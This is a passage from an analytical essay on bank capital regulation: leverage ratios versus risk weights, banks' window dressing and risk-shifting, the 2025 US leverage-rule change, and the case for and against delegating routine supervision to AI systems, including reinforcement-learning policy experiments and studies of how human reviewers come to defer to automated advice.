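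These results are difficult to use as evidence against banks' models. Haldane and Madouros presented their comparison as a test of fine-grained, model-based risk weights. But Aikman and colleagues, whose data come from the same date, note that banks were still reporting Basel I ratios, which had only a few weights, so the comparison was between a crude measure and an even cruder one. It suggests that Basel I's weights made the ratio less informative, but it did not test Basel II's formula.

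Aikman and colleagues tested the formula with a simulation. They built 100 artificial histories of company defaults, each 100,000 years long, by reshuffling ten-year blocks of bond records from 1920 to 2011. A simulated bank estimated its default probabilities from the previous five years, the shortest period Basel II allowed, and set no minimum on the estimates. Its losses exceeded its capital about once a century, ten times as often as the formula is designed to allow. The estimates fell after quiet periods, which reduced the bank's capital before the next wave of defaults. Losses never exceeded capital under Basel I's flat weight or Basel II's standardised weights.

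Those simple rules also required about 50% more capital, so the comparison was uneven. But the standardised weights still did better after Aikman and colleagues scaled them down so that they required the same capital on average.

With about 20 years of data, the models came close to the intended failure rate. When Aikman and colleagues set a minimum default rate for each rating grade at half its historical rate, losses no longer exceeded capital in any grade from AA to B, and the models generally required less capital than the standardised weights. For the worst borrowers, the models had fewer shortfalls than the fixed weights even without this minimum, though they required two to three times as much capital. These results are better evidence for putting a crude limit under a model, as the output floor does, than for abandoning it. The simulation also left out gaming by banks, which is half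 of the case for simplicity.

When Haldane and Madouros repeated their test on 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed, the result reversed. The risk-based ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio on its own did not. They suggested that small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work. They also suggested that the leverage ratio may have stopped being informative because American banks, unlike most others, already had to meet one, which would be an example of Goodhart's law.

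Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) found the same reversal among large banks, for which the first explanation is less convincing. The risk-based ratio was the better predictor in North America, and the leverage ratio was better in the rest of the world. This fits Goodhart's law, since the leverage ratio was the weaker predictor only where banks already had to meet a leverage requirement. But the sample had only 76 banks, and the two regions may also have faced different risks, as Buckmann and colleagues say. Still, a regulator who makes the leverage ratio the main rule because of its record before 2008 should expect it to become a worse predictor.

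### How banks respond to a leverage limit

A leverage limit brings back Basel I's incentive to prefer risky assets, in a stronger form, because even government bonds count in full. Under a 4% minimum, a bank needs €4m of capital to hold either €100m of government bonds or €100m of loans to struggling companies. If the bonds earn 0.2% more than they cost to fund and the loans earn 2% more, the bank makes €0.2m on the bonds or €2m on the loans with the same capital.

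American regulators introduced a leverage rule in 1981. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, complained that it encouraged some banks to cut their holdings of safe, liquid assets, and regulators moved to risk-based requirements at the end of the decade. *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) reports that the only study of the time found no significant shift towards risk. But the 1981 rule covered every bank and rarely constrained any of them, so its effects were hard to test.

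Choi and colleagues studied its successor, the supplementary leverage ratio, which counts many off-balance-sheet commitments as well as assets. They compared the 15 large American banks subject to the rule with the next 18 by size, using confidential records of more than 75,000 securities. After regulators settled the details in 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the other banks'. Higher yields usually mean higher risk, and the covered banks were buying riskier securities as well as selling safe ones. They began this shift more than three years before the rule took effect in 2018.

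Their loans did not shift in the same way. *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020) suggests that it may be cheaper to add risk by buying securities than by finding new borrowers. The banks closest to the limit also raised their leverage ratios, so the banks did not clearly become more likely to fail. But the rule was meant to make them safer, and it did not clearly do that either.

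British evidence is more favourable. Banks subject to the UK leverage ratio did not increase the risk of their assets, and the cost of insuring their debt against default fell relative to other banks', according to 2023 research quoted in Finadium's *Bank of England working paper*. The incentive to take more risk is real, but its effect seems modest and seems to vary between countries.

Banks can also raise their reported leverage ratio by shrinking their balance sheets for a day. A bank with €5bn of capital and €130bn of assets has a leverage ratio of 3.85%. If it pays back €5bn of short-term borrowing just before the reporting date, it can report exactly 4% and borrow the money again the next morning. Repos, in which a bank raises cash by selling a security and agreeing to buy it back, are well suited to this because they often last only a day. The cash adds to the bank's total assets but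 has a risk weight of 0%, so it affects the leverage ratio but not the risk-based one.

Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, tracked the repos of 36 large euro area banks day by day from 2016 to 2021. The banks cut their repos by about 12.5%, or €66bn, before the end of a quarter and by up to 25%, or €132bn, before the end of a year. The timing suggests that the reporting date caused the cuts, because two-week repos began to fall ten or eleven trading days before it and overnight repos only in the last two days. Banks with low leverage ratios cut more, while a bank's risk-based ratio made no difference. Some of the extra fall in December occurs because regulators use year-end figures to decide how much additional capital the most systemically important banks need.

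Regulators can fix this kind of gaming fairly simply by making banks report an average over the quarter instead of the figure on its last day. Bassi and colleagues recommend this for the leverage ratio. The risk-shifting problem is harder to fix, because any rule that treats all assets alike will create it.

### Several crude limits at once

A defender of simple rules can answer that regulators can use several simple measures together. If a bank swaps government bonds for risky loans, its leverage ratio stays the same but its risk-based ratio falls, even with very rough weights. If it loads up on assets whose risk weights are too low, the leverage ratio limits how far it can grow. A minimum for stable funding makes it harder to fund either strategy with overnight borrowing. Evading all three is harder, because the bank has to find a risk that none of them captures, but it is possible. A bank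 full of long-dated government bonds might pass all three and then lose heavily when interest rates rise.

Buckmann and colleagues tested such a combination on their 76 banks. They flagged a bank if it fell below any of three thresholds, and looked for the thresholds that caught 85% of the failures with the fewest false alarms.

| Threshold needed to catch 85% of failures | Used alone | Used together |
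|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 5.00% | 4.15% |
| Risk-based capital ratio | 9.04% | 5.52% |
| Net stable funding ratio | 109% | 76% |

When the three limits were used together, each could be looser and still catch as many failures, with fewer false alarms than any of them alone. At hit rates below 80%, though, the leverage ratio did just as well by itself. The test shows that the measures catch different weak banks, but these banks had not yet had to meet all three requirements, so it can't show how well the measures would hold up once banks started working around them.

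Aikman and colleagues arranged four measures as a short list of yes-or-no questions, like the checklists doctors use for suspected heart attacks. The list immediately flags any bank with a leverage ratio below 4.1%, whatever its other figures. It flagged the Swiss bank UBS, whose ratio was 1.7%, whereas a regression might have offset that ratio with UBS's reassuring figures elsewhere. It did not flag Wachovia, a large American bank brought down partly by its subprime mortgages, because Wachovia's ratios were all good enough. Overall, the list flagged 82% of the banks that failed, but also half of those that survived.

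Such a list helps supervisors decide which banks to examine first, but someone still has to examine them. Haldane and Madouros accepted this, and wanted fewer, more experienced supervisors with a shorter rulebook and more room for judgement.

### The leverage changes of 2025 and 2026

Haldane and Madouros argued that the leverage ratio should be the main constraint on the largest banks, or at least an equal one. The United States moved the other way in November 2025, when its regulators loosened the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio, which applies to the country's most systemically important banks. These banking groups had needed a ratio of 3% plus a buffer of 2%. The buffer is now half of the group's "Method 1" surcharge (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Method 1 is one of two formulas regulators use to set a surcharge for systemic importance, and a group's risk-based requirement includes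 the higher result. A group with a Method 1 surcharge of 2% therefore needs a leverage ratio of 4% instead of 5%. For the banks inside these groups, the buffer is at most 1% on top of the standard 3% (Chapman, *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Final Rule*, 2025). The change took effect on 1 April 2026, and banks could adopt it from January.

Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize rule modifying enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards* (2025) summarises the agencies' two reasons. They wanted the leverage ratio to be a backstop to the risk-based requirements, and they wanted to stop discouraging large banks from low-risk business such as trading US government bonds. The study by Choi and colleagues gives this some support. At the end of 2013, six of the 15 banks fell short of the coming leverage requirement, while all of them had at least two percentage points to spare on the risk-based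 one. The leverage requirement would therefore have been the main constraint on those six banks rather than a backstop.

The change reduces the groups' core capital requirement by less than 2% but cuts the requirement for some of their bank subsidiaries by 28%, according to American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*. The Federal Reserve's board approved it 5 to 2. In the letter *U.S. Regulators should raise -- not lower -- big bank capital requirements*, Berner (2025) and other economists objected that the change would weaken key safeguards adopted after 2008. The head of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, welcomed the end of a "risk-insensitive leverage ratio" as the binding requirement (quoted in FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*).

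The agencies are right that a binding leverage ratio discourages banks from holding safe assets. But this backstop matters most when the risk weights are wrong, and lowering it lets a bank grow further before anyone notices. Haldane and Madouros calculated that guarding the world's largest banks against failure in the 2008 crisis would have required a leverage ratio above 7%, and that a ratio of about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms. The American measure is somewhat stricter than theirs at the same percentage because it counts more exposures.

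At the same time, the agencies proposed easing the leverage ratio for community banks, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Regulators Finalize eSLR Recalibration for Big Banks, Effective 2026*. Small banks that choose to meet this ratio, which is well above 4%, do not have to calculate risk-weighted assets. American rules thus rely most on the leverage ratio for small, simple banks and on risk weights for the largest, most complex ones. In Haldane and Madouros's data, however, the leverage ratio was the better guide for the largest banks and the risk-based ratio for the small ones.

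## The case for delegating routine supervision to learning systems

Haldane and Madouros objected to detailed rules partly because a supervisor would have to redo much of a bank's modelling to notice that the bank was gaming the rules. That objection is weaker if software can redo the modelling at every bank every night. Supporters of delegation would have learning systems do this routine work and make many of the decisions that follow from it, while people would handle rare, political or new cases.

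### BoB, the Bank of England bot

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2019), Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann imagined an artificial supervisor called BoB, the "Bank of England Bot". BoB would take in the rulebook and the patterns machine learning finds in the data, and deal with the banks directly. It would work out how best to achieve the supervisor's objectives, then suggest or make decisions.

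They expected software like BoB to beat any human wherever the possible actions are well defined, as in chess or Go. They thought microprudential supervision was close enough to this to be a prime candidate, and that the opposition to using AI there was social, political and legal rather than technical. They also ranked financial problems by frequency, from the abuse of clients, which happens daily, to global systemic crises, which happen once or twice a century. BoB's job would be easy for the daily problems, where risk is easy to measure, and impossible for the global crises.

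Danielsson and colleagues listed eight things that BoB would have to do to protect the system as a whole. They thought five would be unacceptable: controlling institutions across borders, controlling them across the boundaries between authorities, sharing data across both, responding at random, and making rules by a process that outsiders can't understand. Randomness and secrecy would help because banks can learn to exploit a predictable supervisor, but a bank could reasonably complain if it and its rival got different answers to the same question. The other three were beyond the AI of 2019: understanding cause and effect in unforeseen cases, reasoning about the whole system instead of one part of it, and identifying threats that had not yet done any harm.

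### From checking rules to making decisions

Danielsson and Uthemann later made more specific proposals, starting with the rulebook. Machine learning could help translate it into a logic engine, a version of the rules that a computer can apply and test. Suppose a rule says that a bank may lend no more than 25% of its capital to any one borrower. The engine would contain something like

for every borrower b: exposure(b) ≤ 0.25 × capital

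For the bank in the earlier example, with €5bn of capital, the limit is €1.25bn. Software has been able to do that sum for decades, so the logic engine is more useful for checking the rules against each other. It might find two rules that no bank can both obey, or a kind of exposure, such as a guarantee, that no rule counts. Translating the rules still takes judgement, because somebody has to decide whether two companies with the same owner are one borrower or two.

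Danielsson and colleagues reported in 2019 that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already had its rulebook in this form through a project called Mason, with a bot that could answer questions about the rules. They gave no figures for Mason's accuracy or its effect on supervision. Mason is therefore evidence that a regulator can translate a rulebook into this form, but not that doing so improves supervision.

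The authority could also test a rule before issuing it. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest simulating undesirable behaviour, including behaviour that existing rules do not cover, and then redrafting the rule. A simulated bank rewarded for profit might lend €1bn to each of three companies with the same owner. If the logic engine allows this, the drafters know they must define connected borrowers. Finding the loophole this way is much cheaper than finding it after a real bank has used it, though the simulation can only reveal tricks that its designers' model of banking allows.

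Next comes compliance advice. A bank could ask whether a planned transaction is within the rules and get an answer at once. After that, the system could recommend supervisory actions and eventually take some of them itself. Human supervisors would watch it closely at first, and it would learn from their feedback. In the usual form of this training, people compare two possible responses to the same case, say an informal warning (A) and an order to raise €200m of capital (B). Software gives each response a score r, chosen so that the scores fit people's choices as well as possible under the formula

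probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

It then adjusts the system towards responses with high scores. If the warning scores one point higher than the order, the formula implies that supervisors would choose the warning about 73% of the time.

A system trained this way learns what supervisors approve of, which may differ from what keeps banks solvent. If examiners have tended to be lenient with profitable banks, the system will be too. The authority could train it on outcomes instead, but a bank may fail years after the decision that mattered, and most banks never fail. Feedback from experienced staff is available the same day, which is probably why the proposal relies on it.

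Authorities already have much of the data a learning system would need. Danielsson and Uthemann mention records of past supervisory decisions, banks' assets and liabilities, and institutions' exposures to each other. An authority could adapt an existing general-purpose model to this data at much lower cost than training one from scratch. Legal barriers often prevent authorities from pooling their data, so *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) proposes federated learning, in which each authority trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting parameters.

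### Reading compliance from a shared ledger

In 2019 Raphael Auer of the Bank for International Settlements proposed a different change, "embedded supervision". If banks record their assets and trades on a shared ledger (a database that many institutions maintain together, as with a blockchain), the supervisor can read the ledger instead of waiting for the banks' reports. For the lending limit, the supervisor's software could add up each bank's loans to each borrower at any time and compare the total with the bank's capital. Banks would save the cost of reporting. They would also find it harder to shrink for a day before the end of a quarter, as the euro area banks in Bassi and colleagues' study did, because every day would be a reporting date.

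Embedded supervision doesn't need a learning system, because a fixed formula can do the checking. But a ledger shows that a bank has lent €1bn, not whether the borrower will repay. The bank's capital depends on how it values such loans, so the supervisor would know the bank's exposure very accurately but be as unsure as before about its losses. The supervisor also wouldn't see anything that banks keep off the ledger. Auer's paper proposed a design without testing it, and assumed that courts and other institutions would support the ledger.

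### Six criteria for choosing the tasks

Danielsson and Uthemann use the six criteria mentioned earlier to rate tasks ranging from fraud detection to global crises.

| Criterion | Fraud, compliance and consumer protection | Failure of a small bank | Global systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: is there enough to learn from? | Ample | Limited | Very rare or not available |
| Mutability: do the rules change in response to events? | Very low | Partial | Full |
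| Objectives: are they clear? | Clear | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Authority: who may decide? | One body | Mostly one body | Several, in several countries |
| Responsibility: is it clear who answers for damage? | Mostly clear | Mostly clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Consequences: how bad is a mistake? | Small | Moderate | Very severe |

A breach of the lending limit belongs in the first column. The authority has seen many similar breaches, the rule stays the same from case to case, and a bank that thinks the system has made a mistake can appeal before much harm is done. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that AI could also compare ways of resolving a small failed bank and find the cheapest. Data on such failures is scarcer in some countries than in others. Haldane and Madouros had 442 failures in their sample of mostly small American banks, while many countries have had only a handful.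 A global crisis is the least suitable case on every criterion.

The criteria give no method for weighing five good ratings against one very bad one, and prudential rules need that most. The first column is largely about how firms treat customers, which is outside prudential regulation. Danielsson and Uthemann rate microprudential risk management almost as favourably, with "mostly clear" objectives and "moderate" consequences. But a system that set the risk weight on company loans for every bank would have plenty of data, a stable rulebook and one authority in charge, and a mistake could still weaken all the banks at once.

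### What has changed since 2024

Some reasons for caution are out of date. In the June 2024 version of their paper, Danielsson and Uthemann wrote that AI merely matches patterns and is not good at extrapolation, interpretation, intuition or nuance. They also wrote that systems able to understand and give context for policy decisions did not yet exist. As of late 2026, AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and it often finishes software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Current models can also read a long supervisory file, explain the policy considerations and argue for either side. To some degree, they have two of the three abilities that BoB lacked in 2019, reasoning about unforeseen cases and reasoning about a whole system.

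The six criteria have held up better than the statements about what AI can do, because they describe the task rather than the software. A more capable system needs fewer past cases because it can work from the rulebook and general knowledge. This helps most with events such as the failure of a small bank, but not much when governments disagree about who should bear the losses. In their 2025 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann still say that AI struggles with unprecedented events, but their main reason is that the necessary information doesn't exist until too late, which better reasoning would not change.

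### Experiments in which a learning system chose policy

The most direct evidence on whether software can choose good policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. Researchers have used it in simulated economies to set taxes, interest rates and injections of capital into banks. Setting banks' capital requirements would be a further step.

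Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, simulated an economy in which four or ten workers collect wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for coins. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the revenue is shared equally. In one version, the planner's reward is equality multiplied by productivity. The workers also learn, each trying to get the most income for the least labour. To keep the two sides from endlessly adjusting to each other, the researchers let the workers practise under random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

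They first checked the method in a simpler economy of 100 workers, for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had derived the best taxes mathematically, and the planner found nearly the same ones. In the more complex economy, the planner beat Saez's formula by 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten, even though the workers had learned to avoid tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell into lightly taxed brackets.

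Saez's formula requires an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. A standard regression on the simulated data gave 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3, largely because the regression did not account for the workers' effects on each other through trade. A regulator who estimated each bank's response to a capital rule separately could similarly miss the banks' effects on each other.

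Zheng and colleagues also said that no intuitive explanation was possible for the learned taxes, which were highest on incomes of 39 to 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. A bank or a court would want a reason for a capital requirement of that shape. The researchers wrote that their results were not ready for real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), presents its results as a proof of concept and does not endorse using its learned policies either.

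Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, had a simulated central bank set interest rates. It tried to minimise the average over time of

loss = ½ × (inflation − 2)² + ½ × (output gap)²

where the output gap is the percentage difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustainably produce. They built two simulated economies from American data for 1987 to 2007, one with linear equations and one with neural networks, and replayed those twenty years in each. The Taylor rule, for comparison, is a simple formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the output gap.

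| Average loss | Linear economy | Neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual US policy | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Best learned rule | 1.80 | 1.04 |

The learned rule cut the loss by 45.5% in one simulated economy but by only 6% in the other, although both economies were built from the same data. Hinterlang and Tänzer prefer the neural-network economy because it fits the data better. They also tested their simpler learned rules in 11 other economic models. One rule, which had beaten the Taylor rule by a factor of six in the neural-network economy, stabilised inflation and output about 11% less well than the Taylor rule across the 11 models. Another, which also used the previous quarter's figures, did 19% better than the Taylor rule. Hinterlang and Tänzer could not test their best rules this way because those rules were nonlinear.

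Both simulated economies assume that people behave the same way after a policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas criticised this assumption in 1976, arguing that people adjust their decisions to the policy they expect. Hinterlang and Tänzer argue that the effect is small in their case because they compare fairly similar policies within one period. But banks have already adjusted their securities, repos and models to capital rules, so the assumption would be much harder to defend for prudential regulation. *The AI Economist* avoids the problem in principle, because its workers adapt to the taxes its planner sets.

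Simple learning methods can outperform more elaborate ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) compared nine methods for setting interest rates. The best was standard tabular Q-learning, one of the simplest, which keeps a table of how good each action has been in each situation. It also beat the Taylor rule, but its scores varied widely, with an average of −615 and a spread of ±310.

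### Injecting capital into simulated banks

The experiment closest to prudential policy is from October 2026. Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, simulated networks of 10 or 200 banks that owe each other money and hold a risky asset. When a bank becomes insolvent, its creditors recover only part of what it owes, and it sells its risky assets, which pushes down the price for everyone else. In each period the regulator decides how much capital to inject and how to divide it among the banks that are still solvent. Its reward is

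−(4/3) × budget + change in banks' net worth − losses of outside creditors − λ × new failures

where λ is the penalty for each failure. With 200 banks and λ set at 0.5, the results were as follows. A score closer to zero is better, and the figures for the learned policies are medians over ten training runs.

| Policy | Score | Capital injected | Failed banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −97 | 0 | 184.5 |
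| Spend the maximum, shared equally | −102 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Give the maximum to the bank with the largest shortfall | −286 | 472 | 145 |
| Learned, basic training | −61 | 750 | 16 |
| Learned, improved training | −43 | 392 | 17 |

The learned policies saved more than 90% of the banks for a quarter or less of what it cost to save them all. Most of the benefit came from choosing the total budget well. With basic training, the system tended to divide the money almost equally among solvent banks, and it learned to target particular banks only with improved training. Some training runs failed badly because the system chose a budget but allocated none of it to any bank, so it incurred the cost without rescuing any of them.

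In the first two rows, doing nothing let about 92% of the banks fail but scored slightly better than saving every bank. This should worry anyone who wants to use such a reward in practice. Each unit of capital costs 4/3 and adds 1 to the banks' net worth, for a net cost of 1/3. Spending the maximum of 30 in every period therefore has a net cost of 10 per period, which outweighs the collapse of nearly the whole system when the extra penalty for each failure is only 0.5.

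The system also transferred poorly to new networks. Detering and colleagues trained the standard version on random ten-bank networks and tested it on one it had not seen, where it scored −2.65. It scored −0.82 when trained on that network, and a simple rule of helping the bank with the largest shortfall scored −1.27. One variant of the design did much better on the unseen network, at −1.06, but performance on new small networks was generally weak.

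They also required the system to treat banks in identical positions identically, as a law might. In one test, two identical banks were in trouble and the budget could save only one. The best equal treatment scored −12.47, because both banks failed and caused other banks to fail, while saving one scored −1.53. A human authority would face the same choice but could at least explain in public why it picked one bank over the other.

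Detering and colleagues call their experiments a proof of concept. The regulator in these experiments intervenes in a crisis, which is quite different from routine supervision, and the prospect of a rescue never changes how the banks behave.

### From simulated banks to real ones

Researchers are starting to build simulations better suited to capital rules. Minnella, Pereira and Tereanu (2026), in *The devil in the detail*, simulated an economy with firms, households, banks and a central bank to study capital buffers that authorities can release in a downturn. In the simulation, releasing the buffers kept credit flowing and reduced defaults. The researchers chose which policies to test, but a learning system could in principle search many more. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) uses language models to play depositors and compares their behaviour with laboratory experiments on people.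 *Reinforcement Learning Policy Recommendation for Interbank Network Stability* (2022) applies reinforcement learning to a simulated interbank market to recommend how banks should form lending agreements with each other.

Before anyone used such a system on real banks, its simulated banks would have to respond to rules roughly as real ones do, including by looking for ways around them. Data on past rule changes could help. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a model can learn how the private sector reacts to policy if its data includes enough policy changes, but not how it would react to kinds of change absent from the data. The American, British and euro area studies of leverage rules are a modest start. The system's policy would also have to do well in several simulations built by different people, since Hinterlang and Tänzer's results show that much can depend on which simulation is used.

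A sensible authority would first compare the system's recommendations with its supervisors' decisions, without acting on the recommendations. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest testing on standard tasks and hypothetical crises. None of these tests would show how banks behave once the system's decisions affect them.

These difficulties mostly concern systems that choose policy. The case for delegation is stronger for systems that apply existing rules to individual banks, because they need much less.

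### Why supporters would delegate routine decisions

Financial supervisors are short of staff. In the World Bank paper *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) say that no authority can assess every risky activity at every bank, even in rich countries, and that hiring more staff is not realistic in most places. Supervisors spend much of their time collecting, validating and cross-checking data before they can use any judgement. Dohotaru and colleagues expect software to take over some processes entirely where no judgement is needed, but they expect people to keep making all the critical decisions.

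Software could examine every bank instead of a sample, but wider coverage also creates more work. Suppose an authority oversees 4,000 banks, 40 of which have a serious hidden problem. A system that catches 90% of the problem banks and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones would raise 234 alarms, 198 of them false. Either people investigate all 234, which uses up much of the time saved, or the system settles the simpler ones itself. An authority that widens its coverage therefore tends to move from using software as an aid to delegating decisions to it. Wider coverage also depends on good data, and Dohotaru and colleagues report that many supervisors still collect theirs by email.

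Speed matters more as banks adopt AI. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that supervision through PDF reports, periodic inspections and face-to-face meetings will not keep up. A bank could use AI to find a form of borrowing, perhaps through derivatives, that has the same economic effect as ordinary debt but counts differently under the leverage ratio. An annual inspection might find this a year late. Danielsson and Uthemann would let supervisors' systems query banks' systems directly, and would make some emergency lending automatic.

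Supporters also expect more consistent decisions. Two examiners may grade the same bank differently, while one system with fixed settings should treat similar banks the same way. However, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that changing the software around a fixed language model changes how well it complies with banking conduct rules, and that the effect differs between models. An authority would therefore have to test the model and its software together. Danielsson and Uthemann also point out that a blind spot in the only system affects every bank, while one examiner's affects only a few.

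Finally, human supervisors have a mixed record. In 2008 no authority had an overview of the whole market for structured credit, the repackaged loans at the centre of the crisis, partly because each authority kept its data to itself. A system with access to all the data might have done better, if anyone had known to ask it about structured credit. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. A tool that only flagged problems would not have helped much with those weaknesses. The argument for delegating the decision is that a system might have ordered the bank to fix them sooner, but one trained on the same supervisors' feedback might also have learned to wait.

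## The case for keeping decisions with human supervisors

Most authorities that use AI describe a much smaller role for it than BoB's. The software collects and sorts the material, and a person decides what to do about the bank. *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study of authorities in emerging and developing economies, recommends that supervisors keep the final say on any decision AI helps with and be able to explain that decision. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, takes the same position.

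### Why the ECB wants people to decide

Machado (2025), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, argued in the speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision* that financial stability is not a matter of a few simple rules and that supervision has "no well-defined target function to be optimised". A target function is the quantity a learning system is trained to maximise, such as equality multiplied by productivity in *The AI Economist*. In Machado's view, supervisors need a deep understanding of the bank, intuition from experience, human values and colleagues who will argue with them.

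This argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. Nobody has a formula for whether a bank's managers are good enough, but a limit on lending to one borrower has a clear target, and a person who checks it by hand adds little except delay. Someone who favours delegation could also reply that human supervisors have no target function either, and that a system trained on their choices could learn the same unwritten aims. The lack of a formula doesn't settle whether this would work.

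Machado argues for using AI mainly on grounds of quality. Software can read millions of words and connect more sources than any team could get through, so supervisors can spend their time challenging the analysis instead of assembling it. Machado gave no figures for this gain. This difficulty seems common, since 63% of the regulators surveyed for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found it hard to measure AI's value to them.

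### The ECB's tools

The stages of delegation described earlier are, in order, finding information, flagging banks, recommending, deciding and setting the rules. As Machado describes them, the ECB's six named tools belong in the first two.

| Tool | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agora | Holds prudential data from separate systems in one place | Finding |
| Athena | Searches and summarises millions of pages, and shows its sources | Finding |
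| Medusa | Brings together documents on problems that inspectors found and the measures that followed | Finding |
| Navi | Draws the ownership and funding links within banking groups | Finding |
| Heimdall | Reads questionnaires about people who want to run a bank, translates them and highlights passages | Finding |
| Delphi | Combines market indicators and social media to warn of new risks at each bank | Flagging |

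Machado also mentioned tools that might propose a paragraph for a letter to a bank, and others under development that would support "more effective supervisory measures". These tools would come closer to making recommendations.

Even in the first two stages, the system settles some outcomes. Suppose a candidate for a bank's board discloses an old lawsuit on page 61 of the paperwork, and Heimdall doesn't highlight it. The supervisor still makes the decision, but perhaps without reading page 61. Flagging has the same weakness. In the earlier example of 4,000 banks, a system that caught 90% of the 40 problem banks would leave 3,766 banks unflagged. Four of those would have a serious hidden problem, and they would be left alone without anyone having decided to do so.

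### Other authorities

Brazil's central bank supervises nearly 1,900 institutions. It has tried about 40 AI projects since 2018, and ten have led to tools now in use, according to Boeddu and colleagues. One of these tools, ADAM, can analyse up to three million loans and other exposures to find those where a lender may have recognised too little expected loss. Supervisors then consider the results. Such tools are especially useful for low-risk institutions that might otherwise get little attention. But because supervisors may not be looking closely at these institutions, a loan that ADAM misses there may go unnoticed for a long time.

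South Africa's Prudential Authority saw early on that its staff wanted to use generative AI in their daily work, and concluded that stopping them would be hard. It began a trial of a commercial language model for authorised staff, with training and restrictions on sensitive data. With a general-purpose tool like this, the stage of delegation depends partly on what people type. If a supervisor asks for a summary of a bank's recovery plan and then asks whether the plan is good enough, the tool's use has shifted from finding information to making a recommendation, without any change by the authority.

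One central bank has an AI agent that identifies high-risk areas at a bank and suggests next steps to the central bank's analysts. It has cut the time for a review from a week to less than a day, according to Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, who wrote about AI adoption for S&P Global with a supervisory technology consultancy. They do not name the central bank or report how often its analysts reject the suggestions. In general, they found that supervisors' agents were mostly experimental and that those used in supervisory work advised inspectors rather than making decisions.

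Surveys of how many authorities use AI give very different answers, because they ask about different things.

Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) counts any use of AI for supervision, the most common being summarising documents. The other sources use stricter criteria for what counts.

| Survey | Authorities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Banking, 2026 | 35 | About 74% use some AI, up from 24% in 2025 |
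| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026 | 130 | 18% are scaling up AI, 33% are piloting it, and 48% are exploring it or not engaged |
| Boeddu and colleagues, 2025 | 27, all in emerging or developing economies | 11% use AI for core supervisory work |
| Fernández and colleagues, 2025 data | 148 | 2% have sustained use of generative AI |

The figures suggest that many supervisors now have AI tools, but few authorities have reorganized their main work around them. Banks have moved faster. Montagner (2026), in *Encouraging innovation, managing risks*, reported that over 85% of the banks the ECB supervises use AI. So far, human supervisors still make the decisions partly because few authorities have systems that could do so instead.

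### How trusted advice becomes the decision

Danielsson and Uthemann expect the human decision to become a formality as staff learn to trust the system. This could happen even if every supervisor is careful and honest.

Suppose a system and an examiner each judge whether a bank needs more capital. The system is right 95% of the time and the examiner 85%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree in 370 of 2,000 cases, and the examiner would be right in 85 of those and the system in 285.

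An examiner who knows only these records should defer to the system every time. Following the human view whenever the two disagreed would produce 300 errors in total, compared with 100 for the system alone. The examiner can improve on the system only by recognising some of the 85 disagreements in which the system is wrong, perhaps because a bank's finance director said something in a meeting that isn't in the data. Without such knowledge, forming an independent view takes time and never changes the result, so a busy examiner will probably stop doing it.

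If an update reduced the system's accuracy to 80%, the two would disagree in 580 cases out of 2,000 instead of 370, and the examiner would be right in 340 of those 580. Deferring would then be a mistake, but examiners who no longer formed their own view would not see the rise in disagreements. Supervisors therefore have a reason to keep judging a sample of cases without the system's help, even while it is more accurate than they are, so that the authority can tell when the system has got worse.

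Fear of blame also pushes supervisors to follow the system. If a bank fails after a supervisor followed it, the authority can say that it used the best tool available, but if the supervisor overruled it, the file will show who made that decision. Danielsson and Uthemann also point out that the system may offer only one sensible option, which makes disagreement harder still because the supervisor would have to work out an alternative from scratch.

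### Tests of human reviewers

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in November 2026, of what happens when a system that people rely on gets worse. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then cut its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

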